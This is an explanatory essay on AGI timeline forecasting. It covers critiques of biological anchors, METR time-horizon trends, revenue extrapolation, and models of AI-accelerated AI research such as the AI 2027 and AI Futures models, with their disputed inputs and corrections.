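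Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) answered that the biological anchors argument did not depend on modern deep learning and allowed for changes in AI methods. The report estimates when brute force would be enough, so AI would arrive sooner if someone found a cleverer route. Karnofsky therefore recommended using the anchors to bound timelines rather than to pick a year. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky's introduction to the approach on Cold Takes, makes the same point.

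This reply defends the report as a rough upper limit, and the report has held up as one. It is a weaker defense of the report's early dates. If cleverer routes can only bring the date forward, the 8% chance by 2030 was a minimum, and people who quoted it as a best estimate were misusing it. Cotra, however, thought the model overstated the chance in the near term, because of possible obstacles such as regulation, and understated it in the long term. Yudkowsky's position also had a gap. He argued that nobody can know the requirement, which is a reason for a wide distribution, but he used that argument to support an earlier date than Cotra's.

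A milder criticism is that forecasters may learn little from the method even if it is sound. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that the combined estimate of training computation covers more than 20 orders of magnitude. At the growth rates Cotra assumed, effective compute takes about 50 years to grow that much, so a forecaster who was unsure whether AI is ten or sixty years away is not much better informed after reading the report.

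### Scaling laws in place of the brain

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, which Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu published in 2023, keeps Cotra's structure but drops the biological comparisons. It uses scaling laws to estimate the computation required. These equations predict how well a language model will guess the next piece of text, given the computation used to train it.

Even a perfect model of human writing would often mispredict the next word, because people are unpredictable. The scaling law includes an estimate of this unavoidable error. Any error beyond it measures how much the model's text differs from human text, which determines how quickly an ideal judge could tell the two apart. Suppose the excess error is 0.1 nats per token (a nat is a unit of information, and a token is a word or part of one). A judge reading human text gains about 0.1 nats of evidence per token and needs 4.6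 nats for odds of 100 to 1 that a human wrote it, so about 46 tokens are enough. If training reduces the excess to 0.001 nats, the judge needs about 4,600 tokens, which is several pages.

If a model can write a whole scientific paper that such a judge can't tell from a human's, it can presumably do the thinking the paper requires. The forecaster chooses a length of text, finds how small the model's excess error must be for text of that length to pass as human, and uses the scaling law to calculate the computation needed to reach that error. The result is meant as an upper limit, because an AI could do a scientist's work even if any judge could tell that a machine had written it.

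Unlike the evolution anchor, scaling laws are based on experiments on AI systems. But the judge sees only finished text, and a paper leaves out the failed experiments and most of the decisions behind it, so imitating papers could be easier than doing research. The equations also cover only training by prediction, and since 2024 AI companies have put growing amounts of computation into training by trial and error on tasks.

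### Which inputs were wrong

The blogger Scott Alexander, one of the writers of *AI 2027*, reviewed Cotra's forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Cotra's figures for spending and the price of computation were close to what happened. The large error was in algorithmic efficiency, which Cotra expected to improve by about 30% a year. Epoch AI estimates that it improves by 200% a year, which means it triples.

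Cotra wrote of this input, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends". The main source was the image-recognition study that Davidson also used, in which the required computation halved every 16 months. Cotra lengthened this to two or three years, partly because researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on something as broad as transformative AI. That adjustment explains less than a third of the error, because even a 16-month halving time is an improvement of about 70% a year, far below 200%. According to Alexander, later research showed that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like the image test, where researchers have already found most of the savings.

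Correcting this moves the medium-horizon anchor's forecast from the mid-2040s to 2030. If algorithms have improved threefold every year since 2020, the requirement falls to about 1.2 × 10³² FLOP by 2025, which is 300,000 times what Cotra's billion dollars would buy. Alexander estimates that effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, which would close the gap in just over five years.

Alexander also reaches 2030, relying on Crox (2025), *Takeoff speeds update*, which puts newer figures into Davidson's takeoff model. Alexander takes this as a sign that Cotra's approach was sound apart from one or two inputs. Crox's breakdown gives the anchors less support. Faster growth in effective compute moved the model's date for full automation of the economy only from 2040 to late 2034. The model reached 2030 only after Crox also cut the training requirement about 5,000-fold, having estimated that 2024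 systems could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. That cut relies on a judgement about what AI can already do instead of a comparison with the brain. Agreement with current opinion doesn't confirm the corrected model either, because current forecasters look at the same growth in computation.

*Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* (2026) objects to the method of averaging the anchors. It argues that averaging reduces error only if each estimate is a noisy attempt at the right number, and that the evolution anchor isn't one, since it consists mostly of computation by nematode worms. Alexander had answered that the extreme anchors cancel out and that removing them barely changes the result. The paper replies that a forecast deserves no credit for reaching a sensible figure by averaging absurd ones.

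The two also disagree about whether Yudkowsky's new method has arrived. From 2024, AI companies got large gains by letting models reason for longer before answering. The rejoinder treats this as the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind, and notes that GPT-5 probably used less than ten times GPT-4's training computation, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Alexander considers the change too small to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. The rejoinder has the better case here, because Cotra's model counts only computation used in training and so misses gains from computation used afterwards, unless somebody counts them as better algorithms.

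Researchers also disagree about the corrected input, the rate of algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that agree on a halving time of six to eight months, or a three- or fourfold improvement each year. But MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, finds a yearly improvement of 16- to 60-fold between 2023 and 2025. Its figure measures how quickly developers learn to match an existing level of ability with less computation. Followers can copy leaders, so this figure probably overstates how fast the leaders advance, which is the rate that matters for when the first AGI arrives.

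### What the old methods are still good for

Direct evidence about AI systems now gives a better guess at the date than any of these methods. The methods can still supply a starting probability and show how strong the direct evidence must be to justify a given forecast. Davidson's 8% chance of AGI by 2036 is odds of 1 to 11.5. To move from there to even odds, a forecaster needs evidence that is 11.5 times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't. If the forecaster starts from the yearly version's 2.6%, the evidence must be 37 times as likely. AI that writes nearly all of a leading company's code could be evidence of that strength, since one would seldom expect to see it a century before AGI. Even odds of AGI by the end of 2027 would require evidence that is 369 times as likely. The 2027 forecasts are for the narrower Superhuman AI Researcher, for which a fair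 starting probability would be higher.

Base rates are most useful for the late end of a forecast, where direct evidence runs out. Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure that present methods will lead to AGI before 2040, and has no idea what happens if they don't. The forecaster can use Davidson's yearly formula for that case. It gives an 83% chance of no AGI by the end of 2100, so the overall chance of none by then is 20% of 83%, or about 17%. The forecaster's median could be as early as 2031 and the 90th percentile would still be after 2100. Anyone whose 90th percentile is 2040 is claiming to be about 90% sure that present methods will lead to AGI by then, and should have to defend that number.

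The anchors also give a reason to expect the yearly chance of AGI to fall if it does not come soon. While effective compute grows more than tenfold a year, developers try a new order of magnitude of training every year, any of which might be enough. Crox expects growth in physical computation to slow from around 2030, when a single company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the next generation of data centres. If effective compute then grows 2.5-fold a year, as Cotra's assumptions imply, each new order of magnitude takes two and a half years. A forecaster who sees no AGI by the early 2030s should then lower the chance for each following year by more than half, unless AI has by then begun to improve algorithms much faster than people did.

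## Extending measured trends in capability and revenue

By 2025, forecasters had enough comparable test results and sales figures to extrapolate from those trends, and no longer needed to rely on comparisons with the brain. They rely most on METR's time horizon. If it keeps growing at its recent rate, AI will complete month-long software tasks about half the time by the second half of 2027. To predict when an Automated Coder will arrive, forecasters must also guess what time horizon it would need.

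### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the shortest take a person about a second. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the professionals METR pays to attempt them have about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the completion times from successful attempts, which one very slow person distorts less than an ordinary average. If METR has no reliable times for a task, it usually uses an expert's estimate. Each AI then attempts every task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.

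METR fits a curve to these results. For a task that takes a person time t, the AI's predicted chance of success is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the chance to 80% and solving for t gives an 80% time horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. With β at 0.6, its 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours, close to METR's own estimate. Because the curve is shallow, the model would fail about a fifth of tasks that take a person 1.2 hours, yet still have a one in three chance of completing a 40-hour task.

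The 12 hours in a 12-hour horizon is how long the tasks take people. AI agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and the odds vary from one task to another. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of about that length it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

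### Shorter doubling times and a suite that ran out

In March 2025, METR reported that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and put the doubling time at 131 days (4.3 months) since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Some of this speedup came from the change in tasks, because the old suite gave a doubling time of 165 days for the period since 2023. The new suite lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper.

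METR needs both tasks that a model can do and tasks that it can't to estimate the model's horizon precisely. By February 2026, it had few tasks left that the best models couldn't do. Cotra noted that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists an early version of Anthropic's next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more.

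Kinniment and colleagues added longer tasks in November 2026, which extended the range again. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. METR can therefore still measure frontier models on work with checkable answers, but judgement is harder to measure on the same scale. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

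### From a week to a month

A working month is about 167 hours, a twelfth of a 2,000-hour working year. That is 4.2 times a 40-hour week, or just over two doublings. Two doublings from a one-week horizon in November 2026 take 14 months at the original rate and nine months at the rate since 2023. The table extends the calculation to longer tasks.

| 50% time horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4.3 months | Every 3.6 months |
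|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | Early 2028 | August 2027 | July 2027 |
| One working year | March 2030 | November 2028 | July 2028 |
| Ten working years | February 2032 | February 2030 | July 2029 |

Requiring 80% success pushes all these dates back. If the 80% horizon stays at a tenth of the 50% horizon, as it roughly was for Opus 4.6, the delay is 3.3 doublings, or 14 months at the middle rate and almost two years at the slowest.

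Nobody knows which row corresponds to an Automated Coder, so the AI Futures Project has to guess the horizon required for its coding forecast. A low guess is reasonable if most large projects split into pieces that take a month or less. But METR chooses tasks that don't split easily, and an Automated Coder would have to divide up the work and fit the pieces together without human programmers. Raising the required horizon from one month to ten years delays the date by two and a half years even at the middle rate.

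### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a definite test of success. The human times it uses come from people who lack an employee's background knowledge, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone familiar with the project might need much less time. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when reviewers judged the work as a whole than when a program checked it.

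In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tried to measure the gap between the benchmark and real work, using figures from OpenAI and Google on their internal work. Naam converted the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR horizons. At 80% success, the implied horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap stayed at 33-fold, which is five doublings, real work would trail the benchmark by 22 months at the rate of growth since 2023. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. If that continues, the benchmark's doubling time is too short for real work, and the delay will keep growing.

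The size of Naam's gap is less certain than its direction. The benchmark horizons are conversions from another index, and real workloads include some tasks that nobody could complete. If a fifth of a company's tasks were impossible, even a perfect AI would complete only 80% of them, and an AI that made a few mistakes would have a very short 80% horizon. Four months is also a short period for estimating a growth rate. But other evidence supports the direction. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, including the two models with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

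### How far to trust the numbers

Long tasks are expensive to build because timing them takes days of skilled work, and some attempts fail. METR's January suite had 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that about 80% of estimated task lengths are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are probably too high, since the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. A few tasks can also greatly change a model's time horizon. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about seven, almost entirely because this removed its high scores on a few machine-learning tasks.

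The doubling time is much less sensitive to these errors. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The horizons moved by up to a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. An error that makes every task look twice as long, for example, doubles every horizon but does not change the growth rate. A factor of 2.3 shifts the dates in the table by about five months at the middle rate. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a more serious problem that the reanalysis could not rule out.

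A doubling of the time horizon may also represent more progress at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI barely rises as tasks go from 2 to 30 minutes of human time, then rises steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about an hour in February 2025, so the trend since 2023 includes the easy stretch. But that stretch can't explain the growth over the following year, when the horizon went from one hour to about 12. Even the bottom of the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 implies a doubling every five months in that year.

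### Exponential or faster

The AI Futures Project expects the time-horizon trend to bend upwards eventually, even if AIs do not help with AI research. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, so if one is ever built, the trend must have reached infinity by then. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives a more practical reason, which many people find persuasive: an AI that has learned to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should also manage tasks that take several months. A commenter replied that being able to build a large feature in a few weeks does not make a junior programmer ready to lead a project lasting years.

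The commenter's example gives good reason to doubt that the bend will come at a time horizon of a few weeks. It doesn't refute the argument about infinity, but that argument doesn't establish when the bend will come. Before then, the curve could also flatten if growth in chips, investment or electricity slows. METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 better than either a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date.

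### Testing for acceleration

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers more kinds of ability than the time horizon. A single benchmark is useful for only a few years, because early models score close to zero and later ones close to 100%. The ECI joins 37 of them into one scale. Epoch AI gives each model an ability, θ, and each benchmark a difficulty, b, and a slope, a, and chooses the values so that

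1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

comes as close as possible to the model's actual score on the benchmark. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Models that take some of the same tests link the rest together, so GPT-5 and a much older model can share a scale even if no one benchmark suits both. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 on this scale and GPT-5 at 150. The points have no direct translation into hours of work, so the index is better for judging whether progress has sped up than for setting a threshold.

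Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for a speed-up in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It compared eight curves on each measure, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a fixed date. Because a flexible curve can match past data closely and still predict badly, Epoch AI fitted each curve to only the early data and scored its predictions for the following six months, then added the next data point and repeated the test.

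Progress had sped up on every measure except WeirdML. Two straight lines gave the best predictions, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. A single line predicted WeirdML results best, perhaps because models get only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent training has not targeted those conditions.

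Two straight lines describe a single change to a faster, steady pace. Several curves in which the pace keeps rising predicted almost as well, so the test is little help in choosing between a single speedup and continuing acceleration. The three measures that sped up also concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

### A new trend or a one-off gain

Reasoning models arrived along with heavy use of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. If the fast pace came only from companies moving computation into this neglected kind of training, it can't last. Suppose reinforcement learning starts at 1% of training computation and grows twentyfold a year while the total grows fourfold (made-up figures). Its share rises to 5% after one year and 25% after two. Another fivefold rise would take the share past 100%, so reinforcement learning must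 soon slow to about the growth rate of the total.

This is why *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, listed a marked slowdown in 2026 or 2027 as possible. The post put the doubling time at 3.5 months, and METR's latest figure is 3.6, so the slowdown had not appeared by November 2026. That makes an early end to the gains less likely, but the trend may have held only because companies still had room to expand reinforcement learning.

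A lasting change would need a cause that can continue, such as AI making its own developers more productive. Anthropic's version of the ECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), though METR was uncertain of the cause. One company's index can also rise quickly because the company is catching up with its rivals. Todd found that Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index. When outsiders converted Mythos's score to Epoch AI's scale, which includes rival companies' models, the score was roughly on trend.

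### Extending revenue

Revenue avoids some weaknesses of benchmarks, because customers pay for AI that helps with their actual work. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project put the revenue of the leading AI companies at about $20 billion a year and said it was growing 4.1-fold a year. Revenue would have to grow 5,000-fold to reach $100 trillion, which is most of the world's output. At 4.1-fold a year, that would take six years, until the end of 2031.

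Sales then grew faster than this. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue almost tripled. Together the two companies were taking in about $108 billion a year, roughly five and a half times as much as a year before. Their combined revenue would reach $100 trillion in 2030 if it kept growing at the past year's rate, in mid-2031 if it grew 4.1-fold each year, in late 2032 if it tripled each year, and in mid-2036 if it doubled. The growth rate matters far more than the starting figure, since doubling today's revenue would bring the 4.1-fold forecast forward by only six months.

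Todd calculated that combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. Growth sped up partly because Anthropic, which was growing tenfold a year, made up an increasing share of the total, while OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold. Todd asked whether Anthropic could keep its pace once it earned most of the revenue. Anthropic now earns most of it, and its growth has slowed to 47% a quarter, or about 4.7-fold a year. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's annualised revenue had barely changed in the two months to the end of November.

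Todd also doubted that there was enough computing power to sustain Anthropic's growth in early 2026. The AI Futures Project points out that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off. AI might be an exception because it could in principle do any kind of work, but a forecaster who argues this is assuming the abilities whose arrival they are trying to date.

The $100 trillion threshold is as uncertain as the choice of time horizon. If $10 trillion is enough, 4.1-fold growth reaches it in late 2029. The revenue trend is better for forecasting milestones that depend on economic effects, such as transformative AI, than for forecasting the automation of AI research, because sales lag behind what AI can do in the laboratory.

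## Models in which AI speeds up AI research

Forecasts that extend a past trend into the future leave out any speed-up from AI doing AI research. To include it, forecasters model the research process itself.

These models share a feedback loop. Researchers use computing power to improve AI software, meaning algorithms and training methods. Software efficiency multiplied by computing power gives effective compute, which determines how much of the research AI can do. As AI does more of it, the same human staff get through more research, and software improves faster.

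### The loop in two equations

Kwa's model for METR is the easiest to follow. Its first equation gives the speed of software progress:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

- S is software efficiency, or how much a given amount of computation achieves, and S′ is how fast S is growing.
- L is human labour, and C is computing power.
- f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do.
- α and ζ determine how much research output rises with extra labour and extra computing power.
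- β determines how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better.

If β were zero, a constant research effort would keep S growing by the same percentage every year. At 0.65, the middle of Kwa's range, each doubling of S cuts that growth rate by more than a third unless research output rises to compensate.

The second equation gives the fraction of tasks that AI can do:

f = σ(v(log CS − log E))

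CS is effective compute, and E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1, and v determines how quickly gains in effective compute turn into automation.

The term L/(1 − f) describes how human staff concentrate on the tasks that AI hasn't taken over. Suppose ten people share ten equal tasks and AI takes over nine. All ten people can then work on the last task and finish it ten times as fast. If the AI finishes its nine tasks quickly, all the work that needs labour speeds up tenfold. This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that the part of a job nobody has sped up limits the speed of the whole.

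Research also needs experiments, which need chips. Kwa assumes that α and ζ add up to between 0.8 and 1, and that labour's exponent, α, makes up only 12–35% of that sum. The last column below uses an α of about 0.21, from the middle of those ranges.

| Tasks AI can do (f) | Labour speed-up, 1/(1 − f) | Research output with the same chips |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.2 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 1.6 times |
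| 99% | 100 times | 2.6 times |

A hundredfold gain in labour therefore raises research output less than threefold. A year's growth in computing power, which Kwa puts at 2.6-fold until 2029, nearly doubles research output.

A rough calculation shows where Kwa's date comes from. Kwa assumes that AI could do 25–50% of AI research tasks in January 2026, when software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. If automation starts at 37.5%, the midpoint of that range, and 1/v has its middle value of 2.85, effective compute must grow about two-million-fold for automation to reach 99%. At 13-fold a year, that takes five years and eight months, until September 2031. Kwa's simulations vary all the inputs and also include a slowdown, in which staff grows only 10% a year after 2029 and computing power grows twofold in 2030 and more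 slowly after that. Their median date for 99% automation is 2032.

Kwa deliberately made several cautious assumptions. AI never automates all the tasks, so people always have some left to do, and doing more of one task can't make up for a shortage of another. The model also has no separate term for research taste. However, one assumption makes the date earlier, because the model combines labour and computing power in a way that lets a fixed staff with unlimited chips make unlimited progress. Lifland finds this implausible, and the AI Futures Model rules it out. Kwa answers that the ratio of computing power to labour changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period, too little for this assumption to matter much.

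Even with these cautious assumptions, the model typically projects 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. But AI did very little AI research before 2025, so there is almost no past data to test the feedback loop against.

### Davidson's takeoff model and GATE

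Davidson's takeoff model, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023, takes its training requirement for full automation from Cotra's biological anchors. Davidson's best guess was that 10,000 times less effective compute would be enough to automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. The model divides research on both software and chips into many tasks, which AI takes over one after another as effective compute rises from that lower level to the full requirement.

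Crossing a 10,000-fold gap would take ten years at the 2.5-fold yearly growth that Cotra's assumptions imply. The median in Davidson's simulations is three years, because companies invest more as AI becomes more useful and AI does a growing share of the research. According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson expected significantly superhuman AI within a year of crossing the gap.

Kwa's equation gives a much wider gap. Going from 20% to 99% of tasks takes a 25-million-fold increase in effective compute with the middle value of 1/v, and nearly 8,000-fold with the lowest. Davidson's guess is near the fast end of that range, though the two aren't strictly comparable because Kwa counts only AI research tasks. Neither estimate is based on measurements of how much tasks vary in difficulty.

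Davidson's model gave AGI in 2040 with its original inputs. Epoch AI's GATE divides research into tasks in the same way and gives 2034 with its median inputs, according to the AI Futures Project. GATE also connects the research loop to the rest of the economy. When AI takes over work, output rises, and investors can put part of the extra output into chips and research, which produce more capable AI.

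This connection can matter long before AI changes national output. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that it also operates within a single company, where a better model brings in more revenue, which buys more chips. In principle, this investment could make progress accelerate even if AI did no research. Cunningham and colleagues expect the economy-wide version to be slower than the research loop. Leaving the economy-wide version out of a model therefore matters more for a forecast of 2045 than for one of 2028.

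### The model behind *AI 2027*

The timelines model published with *AI 2027* in April 2025 was based on METR's time horizons rather than on comparisons with the brain. It forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task as well as a leading company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. The first of its two methods extended the trend in time horizons to the length the forecasters thought such an AI would need, then moved the date earlier to account for AI's help with research. The second estimated when AI would reach the best human score on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research problems, and added time for each remaining difference between the benchmark and real work.

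The most disputed part was a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. The forecasters gave curves of this kind a weight of 45%. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take 45 months in total (4.5/0.1). The curve therefore reaches any time horizon in under four years, whatever horizon AI starts with and whatever horizon a superhuman coder needs.

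The physicist titotal pointed this out in a long critique in June 2025. Someone had changed the model's starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely arrival date was still in 2026. titotal also found two curves that fit METR's data about equally well, but by 2030 one had reached infinity and the other a horizon of only a few months. When titotal ran the model backwards, it implied that AI had sped up research since 2022 by far more than one of the forecasters believed. For the RE-Bench method, the forecasters had fitted a curve to past scores, but the simulation used dates they had chosen themselves instead of that curve.

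In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecasters accepted several of these points. A bug had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder, and fixing it delayed the median by about nine months. Addressing every problem raised by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the median from the time-horizon method with Lifland's inputs from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The forecasters also agreed that many different curves fit the data and that they had combined the parts of the RE-Bench method badly.

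They still defend the accelerating curve and now think it deserved more than 45%. Some critics find an infinite time horizon absurd because some problems will always be too hard for any AI. The forecasters reply that the measure only compares AI with people. This is a good answer, but it gives no reason for the 10% figure. titotal was right that the forecast depended heavily on a number with almost no evidence behind it.

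The forecasters and titotal also disagreed about whether such models should guide decisions. titotal thought precise dates would make people overconfident, and recommended plans that work under extreme uncertainty. The forecasters replied that people can't avoid relying on some estimate, since even someone who starts law school without thinking about AGI is implicitly betting that it is far away. They would rather have a flawed estimate that others can inspect and correct. What happened next supports their argument, because outsiders found the errors in the model thanks to its being public. But nearly a million people had visited the *AI 2027* website within weeks of its launch, before the corrections, which also supports titotal's warning.

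### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project replaced that model in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model, which projects how AI and AI research speed each other up, from the present to superintelligence.

The model's first stage ends with an Automated Coder. The model still uses METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires, but time horizons now grow with effective compute instead of calendar time. A chip shortage therefore delays the Automated Coder, and AI's contribution to research brings it forward.

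Research taste becomes more important in the next stage, which ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher. Better coding lets a company prepare experiments faster, but its chips can run only so many. Once the chips are fully used, further gains in coding add little, and the company has to learn more from each experiment. In August 2026, Lifland estimated that a company's best researcher gets about four times as much value from each experiment as its median researcher. If that is right, improving an AI's taste from median to top would be worth as much as running four times as many experiments.

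In the last stage, AI does all the research and improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence. In some simulations, AI goes from a Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence within months. In others, progress slows, and AI reaches superintelligence only once more chips are available.

With Lifland's inputs, which put the Automated Coder in late 2030, the first version gave a 26% chance of superintelligence within one year of that milestone and a 43% chance within three. It put the superhuman coder of *AI 2027* in 2032. The biggest reason for the delay was that partly automated research sped up progress less.

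### Three ways to place the Automated Coder

The time horizon an Automated Coder needs was still a guess. In the spring of 2026, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon needed at 80% success from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive, according to the AI Futures Project.

In August, the AI Futures Project added two other ways to set the requirement, coding uplift and revenue. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the forecasters extrapolate uplift minus 1. In a simple version, Kokotajlo assumed that uplift starts at 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that the Automated Coder arrives when uplift reaches 20. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

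The full model starts from the same kind of evidence, but uses current uplift and its doubling time to determine how automation rises with effective compute. It then calculates when AI alone would be worth more than the human programmers. In the median case, this happens at an uplift of 32.

One commenter objected that speeding up programmers doesn't show that AI can manage without them, because uplift multiplies the programmers' output, which is zero if there are no programmers. By Amdahl's law, a 20-fold uplift means that AI does 95% of the work, but the last 5% could include decisions without which the rest is useless. Data on uplift can therefore show how fast the human share is shrinking, but not whether it will reach zero. The AI Futures Model avoids the problem by letting its automation curve level off above 100%, at 105% by default, so AI eventually masters every coding task. Kwa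 calls the 105% figure somewhat arbitrary and forecasts 99% automation instead, because Kwa's own curve never reaches 100%.

For the revenue method, the forecasters estimated how much a leading AI company would earn when it first had an Automated Coder. So far, the leading company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. The index was rising by 15 points a year in August, which would imply tenfold annual growth, but they expected a slowdown and used five- to sevenfold. This method links revenue to capability instead of directly to the date, so it can account for a shortage of data centres or for faster research.

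In the August version, a company must also train a new model before it can benefit from better algorithms. Earlier versions left out this delay, and adding it makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

The table below shows how the forecasters' median dates for the Automated Coder have moved. These dates are their final judgements, after adjusting the model's output. The August row comes from Lifland and colleagues.

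| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 | No forecast |
| Spring 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | No forecast |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident, though Lifland's 90th percentile in August was still October 2070. The agreement deserves only a little weight, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before setting the uplift inputs. The methods also share the model's projections of computing power and software progress, so an error there would shift every date in the same direction.

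### When software progress can sustain itself

In these models, better AI speeds up research, but the remaining improvements also get harder to find. An intelligence explosion happens only if the gain in speed is larger than the rise in difficulty. It is therefore not guaranteed, although the mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably cause one.

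Suppose AI does all of a company's research and the company gets no more chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Forecasters use r for the number of times software efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last, leading to a software intelligence explosion. If r is exactly 1, software improves at a steady percentage rate. If r is below 1, progress slows.

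Kwa's first equation gives a value for r if AI replaces all human labour. Labour then grows in proportion to S, and the growth rate S′/S is proportional to S^(α − β). The growth rate rises only if α is larger than β, so r is α/β. With the middle values, r is 0.21/0.65, or about 0.3, far below the 1 needed for an explosion. The most favourable values in Kwa's ranges give about 1.2. In Kwa's actual model, people always do some of the work, which rules out an explosion unless labour or computing power itself grows faster than exponentially.

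Davidson and Houlden instead estimate r from how quickly the computation AI needs to reach a given level of performance has fallen. They raise that estimate because better software also makes AI more capable with the same amount of computation. Cunningham and colleagues use a simpler version of this approach. They assume that software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so r is ln 3/ln 3, or 1. One of the estimates they cite has efficiency growing tenfold a year, which would raise r to 2.1, so uncertainty about past progress is enough to determine whether the forecast includes an explosion.

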